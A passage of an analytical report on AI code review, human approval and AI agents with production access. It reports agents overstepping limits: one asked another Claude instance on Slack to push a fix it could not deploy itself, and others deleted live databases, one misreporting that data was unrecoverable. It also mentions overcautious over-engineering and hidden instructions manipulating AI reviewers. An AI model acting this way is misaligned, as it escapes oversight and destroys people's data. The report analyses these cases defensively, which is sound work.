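Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had the same problem. Across all repositories, the agents' changes that later needed a fix had received slightly fewer review items than the rest. But when they compared changes within the same repository and allowed for the number of files, a change with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. This is probably because difficult changes get more comments and have more faults, not because reviewers' comments cause faults.

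### The comparison that would answer the question

Random assignment removes this problem. A company could let its classifier pick out low-risk changes as usual, then randomly decide whether each one must be reviewed by a person before it merges or can merge on the AI's approval alone. Both groups would get the same tests and AI review, and the company would count reverts, fixes and incidents over the same period after each merge. It should compare the groups as assigned, even if some authors in the second group ask for a review anyway, because moving their changes to the first group would bring back the self-selection.

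Such a trial has to be large because failures are rare. The usual formula for the number of changes in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates with and without human review. Using 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and using 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For the doubling from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent considered above for Vercel, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.01192/0.000016, or about 5,840 changes per group.

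Voluntary reviews raise that number. If people still reviewed 43 per cent of the changes in the trial's second group, as at Vercel, and those reviews were just as effective, that group's revert rate would be only 0.63 per cent, and each group would need about 15,400 changes.

Using a more sensitive outcome, such as whether a change later needs a fix, would reduce the number of changes needed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found verified fixes for 2.34 per cent of people's changes, and detecting a doubling from that level takes about 970 changes per group. A team that merges 400 eligible changes a week could collect enough in five weeks, then wait 30 days for fixes. Low-risk changes probably need fixes less often than the average change, so the number needed would be somewhat higher.

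Serious incidents are the hardest to study. If one change in 10,000 causes an incident, detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 235,000 changes per group. Meta's system can review 25,000 changes a day, so it could supply both groups in under three weeks, but people would have to review 235,000 changes that they currently don't. A trial that measured reverts instead would need far fewer human reviews, because half a day's changes would be enough.

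### Will inspection by agents replace human review?

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that mandatory human review is already obsolete for most changes. Review has four accepted goals: finding defects, enforcing standards, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. Monperrus holds that agents can serve all four at lower cost. They can read the whole file, its history and its tests, while a person usually reads only the changed lines, and they can write explanations on request.

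Monperrus argues that having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. Looking for subtle errors in plausible code takes so much effort that reviewers approve it because it looks right and the tests pass, and the queue grows as agents produce more code. Review also takes 10 to 15 per cent of developers' working hours at large organisations, and as agents improve, there are fewer faults that only a person would catch. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

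The growing volume of changes is clearly straining human review at some companies. At Meta, changes per developer rose by 51 per cent in a year, and the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. One team at Honeycomb felt that most of its work had become an endless stream of code reviews.

The claim that agents already review as well as people is less well supported. Monperrus relies heavily on a benchmark of repairing known bugs, which is a different skill from reviewing code. Vaughan (2026), in *The End of Code Review?*, points to c-CRAB, a benchmark from the National University of Singapore on which review agents together handled only about 40 per cent of real review tasks in June 2026. Newer models may well do better. The cost argument also depends on how many faults a person would catch that the agents miss. Nobody has measured that number, but a randomised trial would.

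Monperrus concedes that an AI reviewer can silently approve a bad change, that hidden instructions can manipulate it, and that it may miss the same problems as whoever wrote the change. One proposed remedy is to require several independent agents to agree. The evidence on shared errors makes this less reassuring, because models may agree when they have all made the same mistake.

Another reply is that finding bugs was never the main benefit of human review. Monperrus cites Microsoft researchers who concluded that reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep logical errors. By Monperrus's own account, those researchers valued review mainly for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable. An agent that finds more bugs does not replace those benefits. It can explain every change in writing, but a colleague who no longer has to approve changes may never read the explanations.

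Companies can try to spread the knowledge in other ways. Honeycomb has built bots that tell the relevant people what is being released, and Monperrus suggests pair programming and mentoring. Adams and colleagues consider the trade-off acceptable at Meta for now because the exempted changes differ from those that people usually review. They warn that this could change as the system covers more. Practitioners "sharply disagree" about whether agents' work is reducing the understanding that review once built, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026).

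Review also assigns responsibility. In *The Merge Is the Signature*, Voss proposes that whoever approves a change should be named as responsible if it fails, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 29.3 per cent gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, twice the share who gave it for a human-written one. Intercom holds the engineer who ships a change accountable for it. This makes it clear whom to call when the change fails, but that engineer may not have written the code or read it closely.

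In *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, Crosley accepts that mandatory human approval is finished and expects people to move from inspecting code to being responsible for what it is meant to do. For example, somebody would still have to decide what the web shop's invoices should say, even if nobody read the code that prints them. This seems the most plausible way to divide the work for routine changes, provided that the person checks that the result does what was intended.

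### Safeguards after the merge

Code review cannot catch some faults. Rootly, which sells incident-management software, had an agent help move its feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off) from one system to another. The agent flipped the wrong flag in the wrong system and broke a feature in the test environment for hours. *Stop trying to review AI's code faster* (Rousseau, 2026) explains that the code was correct and the tests passed, but the agent had lost track of which system was in use.

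Rootly therefore relies more on what happens after the merge. According to its *Why we got rid of our small-PR rule*, every significant feature goes into production switched off. The company turns it on for its own team, then for a handful of customers, then for 10 per cent, and finally for everyone. If something breaks at 10 per cent, staff switch the feature off, and the other 90 per cent never see the fault.

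Rootly labels pull requests by the damage they could do and no longer limits their size. A 3,000-line feature behind a flag can count as low risk if it changes no database structure or shared interface and goes to internal users first. A 12-line change to the index of a table with 50 million rows is high risk. Every pull request must come with a plan for undoing it, including any repairs to data. People still review the changes, but a low-risk one may get only a quick check.

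Flags limit how many customers a fault reaches, and fast releases limit how long it lasts. Honeycomb releases everything that is ready once an hour, so a bad change without a flag reaches all customers but can be removed within the hour. Rousseau wants releases to roll back automatically when errors exceed a set limit, but adds, "I won't claim it works yet." Rousseau also thinks safeguards like these, more than AI review, explain why Intercom's downtime from breaking changes fell by 35 per cent while its deployments doubled.

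InfoQ's *Rootly Drops Small PR Rule as Agentic AI Changes Code Review Economics* reports a more radical view from Patrick Debois, a founding figure of the DevOps movement, which joined software development with operations. He argues that pull requests suit open-source projects, where strangers have to earn trust, but are increasingly hard to justify inside a team that shares its goals.

However, gradual release only catches faults that show up in monitoring while few people are exposed. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, a trial on 500 users has a 95 per cent chance of showing nothing. Flags can also be faulty, and Rootly gives the example of a flag that controls the normal path through the code but not the error path. Switching a feature off doesn't undo a leak or repair data the feature has already corrupted, so changes that touch customers' records still need a person or an automated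 check to catch faults before release.

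## How far have AI developers gone in their own codebases?

Anthropic and Meta both let some changes to their own code merge without a person reviewing them first. Anthropic adopted this practice in steps during 2026, and its public statements describe most of them. Meta has published detailed conditions that a change must meet to merge this way.

### Anthropic's statements from March to October 2026

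When Anthropic released its Code Review product in March, it was already running the product's agents on nearly all its own pull requests. Anthropic explained that each engineer's code output had tripled in a year and that reviewers only skimmed many pull requests. With the agents, the share of pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 per cent. Anthropic left approval to people.

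By July this had changed for part of the code. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) asked whether a person reviews every line. Cat Wu replied that code owners still review all changes to the core of the product by hand, but that the AI reviewer does the whole review for changes to the "outer layers".

Wu described this as the result of more than six months' work. At first people reviewed everything, then the team dropped human review for files where it judged that the AI was "catching 100% of the issues". After an incident, the team adds the pull requests that caused it to a set of tests for the AI reviewer. The 100% figure can only cover issues that somebody found. Once people stop reading those files, the team will learn what the AI misses mainly through incidents.

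Wu also said that Claude Tag, an agent that works inside the chat service Slack, "lands" 65 per cent of the product engineering team's pull requests. Later in the summer, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, said in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that across the whole company, Claude writes about 80 per cent of merged code and Claude Tag merges more than half of all code.

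The 80 per cent figure measures authorship, so it doesn't show who approved the code. The merge figures could mean that Claude Tag performs the merges itself, or they could count every merged change that began as a request to Claude Tag. Wu described sessions in which engineers take such a change "to the finish line".

In October, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had averaged around 2,500 merges a day in May and was merging over 30,000 a day as of September. The later figure looks like a peak rather than an average. The company's chart, reproduced in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026), shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a maximum of 30,401 on 9 September. Based on the early September figure, daily merges still rose nearly sevenfold in about four months.

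The chart also suggests that people still determine how fast code is merged. In *Anthropic's Scion*, Newman (2026) was surprised that merging slows at weekends. At the end of July, during a week the chart labels "quiet week", the count fell below 1,000 a day. If agents found, wrote and merged most of the work on their own, weekends should make little difference. Staff probably still start or approve much of it, although they may have deliberately held back merges in the quiet week.

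By mid-July Anthropic had moved nearly all changes to its main codebase from GitHub's review system to Antique, a review tool it built for itself. Seven people built Antique in five months, along with a version-control system called Scion and half a dozen related systems.

### What a change goes through before and after the merge

Claude Code has its own repository, separate from the main codebase, and Osmani, Lunt and Wang describe how a change moves through it. Before a pull request exists, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reads the diff without having seen the first one's work. Once the pull request is open, required checks must pass. Several agents look for bugs, and others vote on each finding to filter out false alarms. A separate review covers security faults. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.

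A classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. Finally, a merge queue reruns the checks on the latest shared code with the change applied. If the classifier requires no approval, the change can enter the shared code after only automated checks.

So the tests still come before the merge, and Anthropic releases new features gradually afterwards. Its staff use a new feature first, behind a flag. The feature then goes to customers on the "latest" release channel, and later to those on the stable channel. If something breaks, engineers turn off the flag or revert the change.

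Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the company's automated test jobs increased 25-fold in six months. The company responded with test impact analysis, which selects the tests that a change could affect. This saves computing power, but if the selection wrongly leaves out a test, a change can merge with a fault that the test would have caught.

Agents also respond to the reviews. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) reports that on the Claude Code team, an agent commonly repairs failed checks and fixes the problems reviewers raise, so the author may come back to a pull request that has already been updated. When agents both review and respond, the exchange can go on for a long time. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) describes a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and says the reviewer now stops after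 three rounds and asks the author to rethink.

AI reviewers can also object too much. The engineers who built Scion had to stop Claude from over-engineering parts of it to address hypothetical problems Claude had raised in its own reviews. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

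### What people still check

Changes to some files in the Claude Code repository always need a person's approval. paddo lists billing, the auto-updater and the files that configure the automated checks. A fault in the auto-updater could stop the company from sending out a fix, and anyone who can edit the check configuration can switch off the protections that other merges depend on. Changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives its model, also need its owner's approval.

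In this process, Anthropic's team lowers the number of people who must approve a change, sometimes to zero. It never counts an agent's approval as a person's, unlike on GitHub, where Copilot's approval can count as one.

The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human in the loop, who can be the author, and with no increase in reverts or incidents. A change can therefore meet the goal even if only the engineer who requested it has looked at it. According to InfoQ, the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, so that engineer may not know the surrounding code well.

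According to Osmani, Lunt and Wang, the team was merging over twice as many pull requests by September as it had in June, and the share it later reverted had dropped by over 40 per cent. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40 per cent, the number of reverts would have risen by a fifth (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The lower share is still encouraging for a team that was reducing human review, but it could come from better code as much as from better reviews, because Anthropic released several new models in those months.

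Clinton describes a similar arrangement for the company as a whole. Anthropic sorts its code by risk and decides how much to automate for each part. Some entire codebases require strict human approval. Elsewhere, several agents review each pull request. Each agent has a narrow task and access to information about past incidents.

A new AI reviewer starts in "shadow mode", where it posts comments for people to approve and has no authority of its own. The security team also tries to get malicious changes past it. Once a reviewer can approve changes, the system logs each approval with the reasons for it, and people check a sample weighted toward riskier changes.

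Sampling is better at finding a recurring fault than a single bad change. If people check a random 5 per cent of approvals, they have a 5 per cent chance of seeing any particular bad change, but if an AI reviewer makes the same mistake 14 times, they have about a 51 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of seeing at least one case. Checking more of the changes rated as risky improves these odds only if the ratings are right, and a change that was wrongly approved may well have been wrongly rated too.

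Anthropic also uses Claude to assess plans for new projects before coding begins, a job its security staff used to do. A team can now approve its own project if Claude rates the risk as low enough.

Clinton estimates that the current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The share for ordinary bugs is probably higher, because the checks in place at the time had already missed these ones. On the other hand, Anthropic uses past incidents to improve its reviewers, which could make them look better on old bugs than they will be on new ones. Either way, the company depends heavily on flags and rollback to handle the faults that cause incidents.

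### Who gives final approval?

Clinton says that engineers focus on "directing, setting intent, and owning final approval", but also that Anthropic reserves human review "for regulated or truly critical code". These statements are in tension if engineers give final approval for all code.

Clinton also describes automated approvals and the sampling of them, so engineers can't be approving every merge individually. Osmani, Lunt and Wang's classifier can likewise require no human review. But the two statements can both be true under at least three readings.

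A person may approve a change without reviewing it. The engineer who asked for the change could accept it after seeing that it works, without reading the code, while a second person reads only critical code. This fits the Claude Code team's goal of having one human approve each change, even if that person is its author.

"Owning" approval could also mean being responsible for it. Engineers would then decide which code the AI may approve and answer for the results, without looking at each change. Clinton writes repeatedly that human accountability is central to the process, and Osmani, Lunt and Wang have a section called "You land it, you own it".

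Or the final approval may be for releasing a feature rather than for merging its code. Wu says a new feature must reach and keep a set number of active users among Anthropic's staff before it goes to customers. Someone could approve a feature on this basis without having approved any of its pull requests.

All three could be true of different code. The difference matters most when something has gone wrong with an agent. An engineer who must accept each change before it merges has a chance to notice one that nobody asked for, while an engineer who is only responsible for the outcome may find out about it from the logs or an incident.

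Anthropic's other statements set different criteria for human review. *Running an AI-native engineering org* calls for it where "domain expertise is important". Changing a rarely used feature may take expert knowledge even if the feature isn't critical, so this rule and Clinton's would send different changes to human reviewers. Perhaps the company's teams have different rules. Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop* tells customers to require a code owner's approval, which is stricter than some of the company's own practice.

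### Do several Claude reviewers count as several reviewers?

Clinton gives three reasons for using several narrow agents instead of one general reviewer. The agents "do not share biases and blindspots", one can catch another's mistake, and none has to divide its effort among too many problems.

paddo, a developer who blogs about AI coding, disputes the first reason. Every reviewer that the Claude Code team describes is Claude, so if Claude has a blind spot, all the reviewers have it. paddo has models from other companies review changes after Claude has reviewed them. In 51 such reviews, the second model found at least one real bug 45 times and a serious one 29 times. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

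This is weak evidence that a different model is needed. paddo reports no comparison with a second Claude review, which might also have found new bugs. Twelve of the 29 reviews with serious findings were of one large pull request, some code changed between the two reviews, and Claude itself judged which findings were real.

A better argument comes from paddo's tests on old changes, in which models have to write the code themselves. On one change, Anthropic's Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, so rerunning it didn't help, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On a different change every model failed, so using several companies' models doesn't remove all shared errors.

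Separate agents protect against some failures. If one agent loses track of its task or overlooks a file, another with a fresh context may not make the same mistake. Separate agents protect less well against instructions hidden in a pull request, because every reviewer reads the same text. Anthropic has other defences against such instructions, including conventional scanning programs that apply fixed rules. Its security team also tries to insert malicious changes, which should reveal some of the weaknesses that the agents share.

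### Meta's conditions for merging without review

Meta's RADAR system first sorts changes by where they come from, and Adams and colleagues describe the rules for each source. RADAR's low failure rates partly reflect which changes it selects.

Meta most trusts changes made by a script that applies one fixed transformation across the codebase, such as moving code from an old interface to a new one. Meta approves the script once, and its changes need no individual review by a person or an AI. If a language model writes the edits, the results vary, so each change must pass a risk-score check and an AI review. To pass the change, the AI reviewer must place every part of it in a safe category, such as removing unused code, and give a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. People always review changes to open-source code, code subject to US financial-reporting law and code that needs additional reviews.

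Meta's coding agent, RACER, follows stored instructions called runbooks, each for one kind of task. Each runbook must qualify separately for permission to merge changes. Over the previous 60 days, it must have caused no production incidents, had few reverts and few rejections by people, and merged a minimum number of changes. Runbooks that qualify still have a daily limit, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or work on sensitive areas.

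This puts into practice the advice to widen an agent's authority according to its record. A clean record is stronger evidence the longer it is. A runbook that merged 600 changes without an incident could still have a true incident rate of up to 0.64 per cent, by the Wilson method used earlier. At 2,000 changes a day, that rate would mean nearly 13 incidents a day. Meta's low starting limits and gradual increases therefore matter as much as the 60-day record.

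RADAR also excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, to keep agents from changing test infrastructure without human oversight. This is more cautious than Vercel's classifier, which treats changes to tests as low risk.

In RADAR, an agent's approved change waits for a set period before it merges, and a person can reject it during that time. Engineers' own changes can merge at once if they pass the automated checks, and a person reviews them afterwards. Those that meet stricter criteria need no human review. The 331,720 changes that RADAR has merged may therefore include some that people reviewed after the merge.

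The rules also differ within Meta, where each organisation can set its own limits. Adams and colleagues say one organisation has relaxed the risk threshold for bots so far that it effectively relies on the AI reviewer, although elsewhere they give ordinary thresholds for the same organisation.

The gain is speed. Adams and colleagues report that the median time to close a change fell "by over 330%", but a length of time can't fall by more than 100 per cent. They may mean that changes reviewed by people took over 330 per cent longer, in which case RADAR's changes closed in less than a quarter of the time.

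### The agent that asked another agent to push its fix

Meta's limits apply to one source of changes at a time. An episode at Anthropic showed that an agent can get around its own limits by asking another agent for help.

When an alert goes off at Anthropic, a Claude agent reads the production logs, looks for the cause and writes a report. It sometimes also writes a fix. Clinton says the agent can only create documents, post in company channels and read production logs. It cannot deploy the fix, which has to go through a separate system with a human reviewer.

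After Anthropic upgraded the model, this agent contacted another Claude instance on Slack without being told to. It asked that instance, which could write code, to push the fix, but a required human review stopped the attempt.

The first agent did not need any new access to do this. It already had permission to post in company channels, which probably seemed harmless when somebody granted it. But if a second agent acts on what it reads there, posting a message can have the same effect as holding the second agent's credentials. A list of each agent's permissions would not show this indirect access.

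The agent's permissions had not changed, but the new model used them in a way that Anthropic had not expected. Clinton concluded that an agent's limits must account for which other agents it can reach. He also concluded that they should restrict access and actions, and not depend on "a model's instructions or what we believe a model can do".

A new model may do something no earlier model has tried, which is a problem for any company that grants authority based on past behaviour. Wu says Anthropic runs a new model through its full set of tests before switching to it, but tests drawn from past failures are unlikely to include such behaviour. Meta's published criteria for a runbook do not mention the model behind it, so a runbook could have a clean record with one model and still be allowed to merge code with the next.

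Anthropic's agents now routinely message each other on Slack, where people can see what they write. The company's rule is to give each agent its own identity for a single purpose, with as few permissions as possible. It records every agent's actions and messages in its central security log. It also treats agents as a new kind of insider threat, with alerts when an agent does something it shouldn't.

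Logs and alerts help staff find out what an agent has done, but in this case human review prevented the change. If the fix had been to code that doesn't need human approval, only the automated checks could have stopped it from merging.

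## How do agents get write access to production systems, and what has gone wrong?

Several AI agents with write access to production have deleted live databases without a pull request that anyone could review. Developers had given some of these agents access on purpose, but nobody knew that others could reach the live system.

### Five routes to production

An agent that a developer starts on their own machine normally works under the developer's login, so it can do whatever the developer can do. Fortune (2026) describes how engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to update a new website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete, and it destroyed the site's network, services and database, which held years of course data. AWS support helped Grigorev restore the data. He wrote that he had relied too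 much on the agent by letting it both make and execute the changes.

An agent can also find a credential in a file. Developers often store tokens, which work like passwords for programs, on disk so that their scripts can use them. Any agent that can read the file can use the token too.

A third route is the deployment pipeline, the series of automated jobs that test and release code. These jobs need credentials, and an agent with terminal access inside a job can use any secret the job can read. In an AWS walkthrough, the company's coding agent Kiro runs unattended in a build job. It edits the code or the files that describe the infrastructure, then opens a pull request. A developer approves the change and a pipeline deploys it. This approval protects production only if the build job's credentials can't change production directly.

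Developers can also connect an agent to a database. A user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, connected it to a database hosted by Supabase to fix a login problem. In *Critical Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, the user reports that the whole database was empty afterwards. According to the agent's explanation, it had deleted all the tables while trying to reset the administrator's password.

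Finally, an agent can have its own account, as does the Azure SRE Agent, which Microsoft sells for running systems on its Azure cloud. An administrator can see what the account is allowed to do and withdraw its rights without affecting any person's access.

People usually give an agent its own account or a database connection deliberately, because somebody has to set these up. An agent can also get access through a developer's login or a token in a file without anyone deciding that it should. Access to pipeline secrets can be deliberate or accidental, because a team may add an agent to an existing job without checking what the job can reach.

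### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent destroyed the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on something else at the time. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published a detailed account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

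The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the live system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a token for Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent a single delete command with the volume's ID. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database, without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

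When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This account, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what went wrong inside the model, because language models can give plausible but inaccurate explanations of their actions.

In its explanation, the agent also quoted one of its standing instructions, a ban on destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code. The rule as quoted did not cover this case, because deleting a disk through Railway's API is not a git command. Crane argues more broadly that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the limits have to be built into the systems that carry out the commands.

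The credential was a Railway API token that PocketOS had created to manage domains, and it gave access to everything in the account. Crane calls it a CLI token, created to add and remove web domains through Railway's command-line tool. Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, calls it a long-lived token with account scope, which is compatible with Crane's account of its purpose.

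Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a narrower token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a single workspace or project, and says that project tokens can be restricted to one environment. He concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Railway knows which tokens it offers, so Crane was probably wrong about environments. But no token on Abdelwahab's list is limited to one kind of operation, such as editing domains. If PocketOS needed the token for its live website's domains, even a token restricted to production might have been able to delete the production disk.

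### The backups and the recovery

The deletion also seemed to have destroyed the backups. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. PocketOS restored the newest other copy it could find, which was three months old. On Saturday, while rental customers were arriving to collect cars, Crane helped the rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data.

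Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has since got all its data back, and Tom's Hardware also reported an apparently full recovery. According to Abdelwahab, the API command had extended the deletion to the backups, which made them look unavailable. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. PocketOS therefore had an outage and days of manual repair, but apparently no permanent data loss.

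Before the PocketOS incident, Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but deletions made through the API were immediate. A Railway employee explained this difference to the customer who lost a volume in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum about a deletion eleven days before the one at PocketOS. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and delayed the deletion of backups.

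The delay helps if an agent deletes a disk, but not if it deletes data inside a database. In the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another Railway customer who had accidentally deleted part of a live database asked for the same kind of recovery as PocketOS. Railway replied that these were "two very different scenarios". Its safeguards covered the loss of a whole disk, so if the agent at PocketOS had logged in to the database and deleted the tables, the company might not have got its data back.

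### Replit and Claude Opus 5

In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a platform on which people build apps by describing them to an AI, deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. The agent could change live data from the start because Replit used one database for both development and the live app, which SaaStr had not realised. SaaStr had declared a code freeze and told the agent eleven times in capital letters to change nothing. The agent wrongly said the data could not be recovered, but SaaStr got it back.

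Replit has since separated the two databases. Its agent can now read a copy of the production data but cannot modify the production database. Structural changes that the agent makes in development, such as deleting a column, still reach production when the user publishes the app. Replit marks the changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy and applies them only after the user approves. But if a table has been renamed and the user approves the changes without confirming the rename, Replit drops the table's data.

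A year after the SaaStr deletion, on 28 July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 erased the live database of a developer's personal project while repairing its structure. In this case the developer had knowingly given it access to production. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing databases. According to Prisma, older versions of the tool plan a structural change by replaying all previous changes in a disposable "shadow database". Hosting companies often block the tool from creating this database, so the user has to supply one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* reports that the agent supplied the address of the production database and that Prisma then deleted all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

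The command was called "migrate diff", which sounds as if it only compares two versions, so a person asked to approve it could easily have missed the wrong address and said yes. Prisma's maker has since removed the shadow database from the tool's new version, which prevents this mistake more reliably than asking agents or people to be careful.

### The television series that no AI deleted

In October 2026 many news sites, citing the newspaper *Aftonbladet*, reported that an AI agent had erased a whole season of a Swedish reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*. Unnamed sources told the paper that the production company Mastiff had given the agent access to its server, where it deleted the finished edit (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). The broadcaster, TV4, postponed the premiere from November to 2027.

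TV4 then investigated and found that a person had deleted the show by mistake and that a backup had failed (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). The raw footage survived, but the show has to be edited again. A working backup would have prevented that, whether a person or an AI deleted the show. TV4 is not a neutral party, but a named executive describing an investigation is better evidence than anonymous sources, so unless more evidence comes out, this was not an AI incident.

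### Amazon's outages

Reports about Amazon in early 2026 concern two episodes, one in its cloud business and one in its online shop. In the cloud episode, Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro caused a 13-hour outage in December 2025 after deciding to "delete and recreate" a system, according to a Financial Times story summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon's AWS* reports that Kiro had inherited the permissions of the engineer in charge, which were broader than intended, so it could act without the usual approval from several people.

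Amazon blamed "user error" and a misconfigured role, and said the same could have happened with any tool or manual action. It said the interruption affected one service, which helps customers track their cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions. It also denied that a second AI-related incident had affected AWS.

The two accounts overlap, since Amazon does not deny that Kiro made the change and the newspaper also describes permissions that were too broad. A person with those permissions could also have deleted the system, but they would have had to choose to do it. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests it also saw a problem in letting one engineer, with or without an agent, act alone.

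In the second episode, in March, Amazon's shop had outages, one lasting nearly six hours. The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that a senior executive, Dave Treadwell, told staff in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. According to Fortune (2026), the newspaper also found that an early version of a document for the meeting named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed this reference before the meeting.

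Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. Perhaps the note described a plan that the company dropped or applied only to some teams. Amazon has publicly confirmed the peer review for production access but not the senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

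If Amazon's account of the March incident is right, restricting the agent's credentials would not have helped, because a person carried out the agent's advice and the agent needed no access to production.

### What would have prevented each loss

| Case | Access the agent had | Who gave it | What would have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Write access to the live database | Replit, by default | Separate databases |
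| AWS, December 2025 | An engineer's role, broader than intended | Amazon, through a configuration error | A narrower role or a required approval |
| Grigorev, reported March 2026 | Control of the live site's infrastructure | Grigorev, who let the agent execute changes | Approval of the list of deletions, or separate credentials for the live site |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Everything in the hosting account | PocketOS, without knowing it | A token without the right to delete production disks, or delayed deletion |
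| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Write access to the live database | The developer, on purpose | A separate test database and no production password |
| Swedish television series, October 2026 | None established | Nobody, according to TV4 | An independent backup |

Separate environments need separate credentials. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the token in the file also worked for production. Replit's current setup is stronger because its agent has no credential that can change production.

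Independent backups determine how much data survives a deletion, but they do not prevent it. Restoring from a three-month-old backup still loses three months of bookings. The backups also have to be inaccessible to the credential that can delete the original data.

A delay before deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have been more than enough. But a delay is useless if the agent can end it early, or if the damage is a subtle change to records that nobody notices for a week.

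A required approval can cover actions that no one thought to forbid in advance. But the approver has to understand the command, and the deletion command at PocketOS identified the volume only by a long string of letters and numbers. An approval screen that showed the volume's name and that it held production data would have given an approver a much better chance of stopping the deletion.

### Agents sold to repair production

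Some products give an agent write access to production so that it can fix faults. Anthropic's incident-response agent, by contrast, can read production logs but cannot deploy a fix. Microsoft and AWS both have a person approve repairs by default, though they limit the agents in different ways.

New Azure SRE Agents run in Review mode by default. In this mode, the agent investigates a fault and proposes a repair for a person to approve or deny. In Autonomous mode, it acts at once and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for production systems and Autonomous for test systems and trusted, recurring tasks. Customers can choose a mode for individual incident plans and scheduled tasks, where the default may be Autonomous, so a team should check each plan. According to Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, only the agent's administrators can approve an action in Review mode.

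An agent's permissions limit what it can access even when its mode lets it act without asking. For example, an agent in Autonomous mode with read-only permissions can't restart a server by itself, but it can ask an administrator to lend it their credentials for that one action. It then returns to its own identity. This avoids giving the agent permanent write access.

Microsoft says the agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool. Commands that only read information need no approval. At PocketOS, an agent read a file containing a token that could delete the database, so a team that lets an agent read freely should keep credentials out of anything it can read. Microsoft also says its system enforces approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure, not for everything the agent can do.

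AWS's DevOps Agent, which the company now also calls AWS Ops Agent, has tighter limits. Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* describes a test from August 2026. The agent could not change anything until an administrator gave it an "action role", which is not set by default. An operator then had to approve every change. During the repair, the agent's credentials covered only the approved operations, even if the role allowed more. The agent repaired a faulty network route, but the system blocked a change to a firewall rule because that action was not on the supported list.

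Under that design, an agent approved to repair a route could not use the same credentials to delete a disk. Microsoft's product also requires a person's approval by default, but the agent's permissions may be much wider than the repair needs. In either product, the agent can still do damage if a person approves the wrong command.

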